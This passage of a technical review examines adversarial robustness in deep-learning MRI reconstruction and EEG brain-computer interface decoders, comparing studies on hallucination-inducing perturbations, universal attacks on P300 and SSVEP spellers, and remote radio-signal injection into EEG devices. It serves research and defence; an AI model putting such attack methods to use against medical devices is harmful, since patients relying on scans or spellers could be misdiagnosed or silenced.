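The two groups' results are compatible with the accuracy-stability bound. Even without added noise, ItNet's average error on knee scans was about 7% of the image's norm. With $r$ at that level, the bound can force amplification only if two images differ by at least 14%. A small tumour would usually change the image by much less, so a network with these average errors could be stable and still fail to show the tumour.

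Genzel and colleagues acknowledge that Euclidean errors may not reflect important visual changes, and that even the winning networks in a fastMRI competition failed to show some tiny, rare abnormalities. They also acknowledge that they can't prove their searches found the worst perturbations, and that they didn't test generative models. They say they don't claim that every deep learning method is stable.

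A classifier applied to a reconstructed image can be fragile even when the reconstruction is stable. Genzel and colleagues reconstructed handwritten digits from compressed measurements and labelled them with a separate network. Small perturbations produced images that people could still recognise as a 9 but that the classifier labelled as other digits. This happened both when a network reconstructed the image and when total variation did. Automated diagnosis from a scan would have the same weakness.

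### False details in current networks

In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) searched for perturbations that insert a chosen false detail. In MRI research, a hallucination is a realistic-looking feature that the reconstruction wrongly adds or removes. Their target was the network's clean reconstruction with a short white line drawn in the centre. They minimised the average squared difference from this target inside the line's region and from the clean reconstruction everywhere else.

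They attacked networks already trained on fastMRI knee and brain scans, using two widely used architectures, UNet and E2E-VarNet. To measure the change in the input, they applied a plain inverse Fourier transform to the clean and perturbed measurements. The resulting images differed by only about 1% to 2% on average. The networks' reconstructions differed by 10% to 76%, depending on the network and type of scan. The networks amplified the relative change by a factor of roughly 10 to more than 50.

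By comparison, in the knee experiment by Genzel and colleagues, the 2.5% perturbation changed ItNet's output by at most about 16% of the image's norm, the sum of its errors before (7.08%) and after (9.20%). This is about 6.5 times the relative size of the perturbation. The two studies used different networks, and Genzel and colleagues had also found the original fastMRI sampling pattern less robust than their own. The extra noise in their training may account for some of the remaining difference.

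The success of the targeted attack is harder to judge. Buğday and colleagues cite the final value of the search's objective, usually $10^{-8}$ or less, as a sign of success. But they limited the perturbation to $10^{-6}$ per measurement, which changed the input image by about 1% on single-coil scans, so typical pixel values were probably no more than about $10^{-4}$ and their squares no more than about $10^{-8}$. Even a badly wrong reconstruction could therefore have a tiny objective value. A short line also covers little of the image, so the average change of 76% for UNet on brain scans suggests widespread damage.

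Adversarial perturbations, even ones that look like noise, are weak evidence for Buğday and colleagues' inference that ordinary noise could easily cause hallucinations in practice. In the ellipse experiment, an 8% adversarial perturbation raised ItNet's error to 19%, but random noise of the same size raised it only to 2.5%. False details do occur without an attacker, though. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) cites a case in which deep learning reconstruction inserted a false separation of cartilage into a joint scan.

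Standard measures of image quality didn't reliably identify the reconstructions with false details. These measures average over the whole image, so a small error in a critical place may barely affect them.

*On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (2025) extends training with noise to the sampling pattern. It varies which frequencies the simulated scanner measures, either randomly or with a single gradient step that increases the reconstruction error, so that the network learns to reconstruct images despite these changes. The variations aren't meant to reproduce a particular scanner fault, but according to the paper they should help with the milder timing errors of real machines.

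### Diffusion models

A diffusion model starts with random noise and turns it into an image by removing a little noise at a time. To reconstruct a scan, it also adjusts the image along the way to better match the measurements. Different starting noise can give different images for the same measurements.

This randomness doesn't remove the accuracy-stability bound. If we fix all the random numbers, the model becomes an ordinary decoder, and the bound applies to it. If we let them vary, the model can show the tumour in some runs and leave it out in others when the measurements don't determine whether it is there. The proportion of runs that show the tumour can then be stable under small perturbations, but no single run is reliably accurate. A doctor could recognise the ambiguity from differences between runs if the model has learned realistic proportions.

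Hallucination is still a problem for these models. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) aims to reduce it by making the model's learned image corrections more robust. It is still an open question how these models' worst-case errors compare with those of total variation when the perturbations are equal in size and the search for the worst one is designed for each method.

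### Where the dispute stands

Researchers disagree about whether networks are less stable than classical methods. The review *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI* describes work by Darestani and colleagues in which a classical sparse method was also sensitive to small perturbations, and the networks were more robust. Buğday and colleagues think the literature as a whole suggests that classical methods are more stable, but say there is no consensus.

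Part of the disagreement comes from comparing proofs about classical methods with tests of neural networks. A proof that a classical method is stable covers images that meet its assumptions, and real scans meet them only approximately. The test results depend on the training noise, the sampling pattern and the strength of the search for harmful perturbations. Buğday and colleagues also mention FIRENETs, a family of neural networks with proven stability, so not every reconstruction network is unstable.

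The limits of the task are less disputed. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a review of clinical studies, notes that the risk of hallucination rises as scanners take fewer measurements. It concludes that no method can guarantee perfect accuracy, stability and freedom from hallucinations at once, and it recommends similar caution with deep learning and conventional ways of speeding up scans.

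## Decoding brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. A brain-computer speller turns these recordings into letters so people who can't speak or move can write. In neuroscience, a "neural decoder" is any method that extracts information from brain activity, whether or not it is a neural network. Some of these decoders have no hidden layers, so researchers can use them to test whether fragility requires depth.

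### From scalp recordings to letters

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied two kinds of speller in *Tiny noise, big mistakes*. A P300 speller shows a grid of 36 characters and flashes its rows and columns one at a time. When the user's chosen character lights up, the brain responds about 250 to 500 milliseconds later with a rise in voltage called the P300. The decoder estimates which row and column caused this response and outputs the character where they cross.

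The other kind uses steady-state visual evoked potentials (SSVEPs). All 40 characters flicker at once, each at its own frequency between 8 and 15.8 Hz (cycles per second). Looking at a character produces brain activity at its frequency and multiples of that frequency, and the decoder finds the frequency that best fits this activity.

The electrodes also pick up brain activity unrelated to the task, which can hide the response to a single flash. Repetition helps because the response follows every flash at about the same delay, while the background differs each time. Averaging 15 recordings leaves the response unchanged but reduces independent background by a factor of √15, or about 3.9. For one of the two people in the main P300 test, the speller chose the right character 64% of the time with 5 repeats and 91% with 15. At 15 repeats, each character takes 31.5 seconds.

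For each flash, the P300 decoder receives 0.6 seconds of signal from 64 electrodes at 240 samples a second, or 9,216 input values. The SSVEP decoder receives 1.25 seconds from 9 electrodes at 250 samples a second, or about 2,800 values.

### Fragile decoders without deep networks

Zhang and colleagues attacked two classical decoders, not deep networks. The P300 decoder forms 16 weighted sums of the electrodes' signals, measures how these sums vary together, applies a fixed nonlinear transformation and classifies the result with logistic regression. The SSVEP decoder uses canonical correlation analysis. For each flicker frequency, it finds the weighted sum of the electrodes' signals that correlates best with waves at that frequency and its multiples. It recalculates these weights for every recording, so it needs no training. According to Zhang and colleagues, classical decoders like these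 dominated practical spellers at the time.

The perturbations were universal for each user. Zhang and colleagues computed them from the user's earlier recordings and added the same pattern to new ones. For the P300 speller, they combined gradients from many recordings as if the decoder were linear. They measured the perturbation's size with the signal-to-perturbation ratio in decibels,

$$20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|}{\|\delta\|}.$$

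In the main P300 test, the signal-to-perturbation ratio during the perturbed periods was about 21 dB for one person and 25.5 dB for the other, so the perturbation's norm was about 9% and 5% of the signal's. It was 7% to 8% for the patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that causes paralysis, and about 5% to 6% for the SSVEP speller. The random noise was normally distributed and similar in size. The group figures below are averages of each person's published results.

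| Speller | Correct, no perturbation | Correct, random noise | Correct, adversarial | Attacker's character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300, person A | 91% | 92% | 4% | 95% |
| P300, person B | 93% | 91% | 5% | 91% |
| P300, 8 ALS patients | 96% | 94% | 30% | 55% |
| P300, same patients, linear decoder | 94% | 94% | 41% | 38% |
| SSVEP, 8 people | 87% | 86% | 22% | 80% |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. Accuracy fell to 10% or less for four of the ALS patients but stayed at 98% for another. With the SSVEP speller, it fell to 3% for three people and stayed at 78% for one. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the eight most accurate of 35 SSVEP users.

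The linear decoder gives the clearest evidence that a decoder can be fragile without being deep. It applies logistic regression directly to weighted sums of the electrodes' signals, so its score is a single weighted sum of the inputs. The perturbations that Zhang and colleagues made for the nonlinear P300 decoder also cut the linear decoder's accuracy from 94% to 41%. Perturbations fitted to the linear decoder would probably have done more damage. Random noise of the same size had no effect on the linear decoder, as we'd expect for a weighted sum over many inputs.

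However, counting all 9,216 inputs overstates this effect. Zhang and colleagues restricted both the adversarial pattern and the noise to frequencies below 15 Hz and a duration of 0.35 seconds. Such a signal has only about 10 independent values per electrode, or about 670 across all 64 electrodes. If the decoder is close to linear, a matched pattern is about 26 (√670) times as effective as random noise of the same magnitude, rather than 96 (√9,216) times.

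Repeating the flashes also helps the attacker. For person A, the speller produced the attacker's target character 82.5% of the time with 5 repeats and 95% with 15. The attacker's pattern follows the chosen flashes just as a real P300 would, so it doesn't average out over repeats as the background signal does.

Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable with the SSVEP speller, because a faint 13 Hz wave is evidence for the character that flickers at 13 Hz. A wave at a randomly chosen flicker frequency, about as strong as the adversarial pattern, reduced average accuracy from 87% to 68%. The adversarial pattern reduced it to 22%, so frequency alone probably doesn't explain its effect.

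The distribution of the pattern over the electrodes may explain the rest. Suppose two neighbouring electrodes record almost the same signal, with a strength of 10, and the difference between their recordings has a strength of 0.1. An attacker adds a 13 Hz wave with a strength of 0.3 to one and subtracts it from the other. The wave is 3% as strong as either signal, but in the difference between them it has a strength of 0.6, against a background of 0.1. If the decoder subtracts one electrode's signal from the other's, the result has a correlation of 0.99 with a 13 Hz wave. Canonical correlation analysis searches for such combinations of electrodes. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it resembles Tanay and Griffin's account of directions in which the data hardly vary. If it is correct, the sensitivity would come from the decoding method and not from training.

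A newer version of the method, which combines correlations from several frequency bands, was even more vulnerable to the same patterns. Its accuracy fell to between 3% and 10% for all eight people, including the two who had seemed most resistant.

### Deep decoders and alignment

Deep EEG decoders usually learn from few recordings, and a person's signals can change from one session to the next. Chen, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy*, therefore make the sessions more alike before applying adversarial training. If $X_i$ is a table of voltages with one row per electrode and one column per time point, the aligned recording is

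$$\tilde X_i=\bar R^{-1/2}X_i,\qquad \bar R=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N X_iX_i^\top.$$

The matrix $\bar R$ describes how strong the signals are and how they vary together, averaged over the session's $N$ recordings. If two electrodes were uncorrelated and had average powers of 100 and 4, alignment would divide their signals by 10 and 2. If electrodes are correlated, alignment also removes the average correlation between them.

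Chen and colleagues tested three convolutional networks on five datasets. In one dataset, nine people imagined moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue, and each recording had 22,000 values. The table shows accuracy on this dataset without perturbations and under AutoAttack perturbations of up to 3% of the signal's standard deviation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Adversarial training used perturbations of up to 1%.

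| Network | Parameters | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Alignment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 1,676 | 60.8% / 7.3% | 56.0% / 33.7% | 69.8% / 34.5% | 73.3% / 51.1% |
| ShallowCNN | 57,804 | 60.6% / 5.8% | 57.5% / 29.2% | 71.5% / 33.7% | 74.0% / 48.3% |
| DeepCNN | 94,079 | 54.1% / 6.0% | 49.1% / 27.3% | 59.7% / 18.9% | 61.5% / 33.6% |

Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy without alignment, as it usually does for images, but improved both clean accuracy and robustness after alignment. Each person contributed only 288 training recordings, so adversarial training may have helped by limiting overfitting. Consistent with this, larger networks generally reached their best clean accuracy on these imagined-movement tasks with stronger training perturbations. Perturbations that were too strong still lowered clean accuracy. When Chen and colleagues trained EEGNet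 with changes of up to 5%, its accuracy under attack rose to 59.2%, but its clean accuracy fell to 67.5%.

The gain from alignment is harder to interpret, because Chen and colleagues add the perturbation after aligning the signals. Alignment greatly enlarges faint differences between neighbouring electrodes. If a difference is 1% as strong as the signal the electrodes share, a 1% change at each electrode can exceed it. A 3% limit after alignment may therefore exclude perturbations that a 3% limit at the electrodes would allow. Alignment alone also didn't always help. On a task with six imagined movements, it reduced EEGNet's accuracy under 1% perturbations from 16.6% to 9.2%.

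### Does a smaller network resist better?

In *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, Chowdhury and Hossain (2026) argue that a lightweight convolutional network can be more robust than established ones. They converted EEG signals into 224 by 224 pixel colour images that show how the strength of each frequency changes over time. Under a single-step attack, their network's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 73.0%, while EEGNet's fell from 42.4% to 5.3%, DeepConvNet's from 47.7% to 6.2%, and SleepEEGNet's from 24.9% to 1.4%.

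The networks differed widely in accuracy before the attack. SleepEEGNet did no better than guessing among four classes, and EEGNet did worse than in Chen and colleagues' tests, which used recordings from the same public dataset. The three established networks were designed for EEG signals, not for images of the signals' frequencies.

Chowdhury and Hossain also report that their network was 99.94% accurate when every pixel value could change by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack must have missed perturbations that fool the network, because a change of that size can turn any image into uniform grey, and a decoder has to give identical images the same label. With four equally common classes, no decoder's robust accuracy can therefore exceed 25%.

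Accuracy at this and two smaller limits was also higher than without perturbations. DeepConvNet scored 99.4% at a limit of 0.1 and 47.7% on clean images. Chowdhury and Hossain attribute their network's strong results to the image format, consistent training and averaging over several networks. A caption about a "robust model" suggests that the figures come from networks trained on single-step perturbations. If so, accuracy may be high because the networks learned to identify the correct label from the perturbation, which the attack computes using that label. Chowdhury and Hossain also describe a multi-step attack, but report results only for the single-step one.

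Their network may not be the smallest. They give no parameter counts, but if each of its two pooling layers halves the image's width and height, as is usual, its last layer alone has about 400,000 weights (56 × 56 × 32 × 4). That is more than four times as many as Chen and colleagues' DeepCNN has in total.

Rehman and Shafique (2026) offer a better-matched comparison in *AERIAL*. They trained EEGNet and ShallowConvNet on the dataset with four imagined movements, then used a 20-step gradient search with five random restarts to find input changes of at most 0.005 in a signal with a standard deviation of about 1. These changes reduced EEGNet's accuracy from 57.4% to 22.8% and ShallowConvNet's from 57.7% to 42.4%. EEGNet was therefore less robust, and it was also much smaller if the two networks were similar in size to Chen and colleagues' versions.

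The two networks differ in more than size, so Rehman and Shafique also removed the smallest half of each network's weights by magnitude and briefly retrained the rest. Accuracy under attack hardly changed, at 23.6% for EEGNet and 42.1% for ShallowConvNet. This is only a partial test of size, because the removed weights probably contributed least. Removing 70% of EEGNet's weights reduced its clean accuracy to 26.0%, close to guessing, but its accuracy under attack was 24.0%, slightly above the full network's.

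Chen and colleagues' results don't consistently favour small networks either. On a two-class task with 60 people, the aligned DeepCNN was more accurate than EEGNet (68.4% against 65.0%) and more robust to 3% perturbations (35.8% against 23.1%). A weak attack and an uneven comparison therefore explain the apparent advantage of Chowdhury and Hossain's network better than its size does.

### What an attacker would need

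The attacks on deep decoders compute a perturbation from the complete recording, but by the time an attacker had the complete recording, it would be too late to alter the signal. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by preparing a fixed pattern in advance, but their attacker still needs recordings from the user, a decoder to compute gradients from and a way to alter the signal before decoding. The P300 attacker must also know precisely when the flashes occur, and the P300 patterns hardly worked on other users. The SSVEP patterns tolerated timing errors and often worked on other users.

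An attacker may not need access to the data stream. In *Brain-Hack*, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023) used radio signals to inject false brain waves into three makes of EEG equipment, including a consumer headset. They made a speller output any character they chose, crashed a drone and caused a meditation program to report false states. The experiment shows that someone can remotely tamper with recordings from working devices. It does not show that decoders are fragile, because a convincing enough imitation of a brain response would mislead even the best decoder.

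Other attacks target systems that identify people by their EEG. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, Tapal and Bagley (2026) altered stolen recordings to fool such systems without knowing how the systems worked. Success varied widely between identification methods. In *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) describe other points where an attacker could interfere, including a device's hardware, its wireless connection and the cloud service that processes its data. They warn that security research lags well behind the technology.

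None of these studies documents an attack on a device a patient relied on. Zhang and colleagues expect that most users would see the wrong letters on the screen and stop using the speller. A patient with no other way to communicate might be unable to tell anyone what had happened, and doctors could wrongly conclude that the patient can't communicate.
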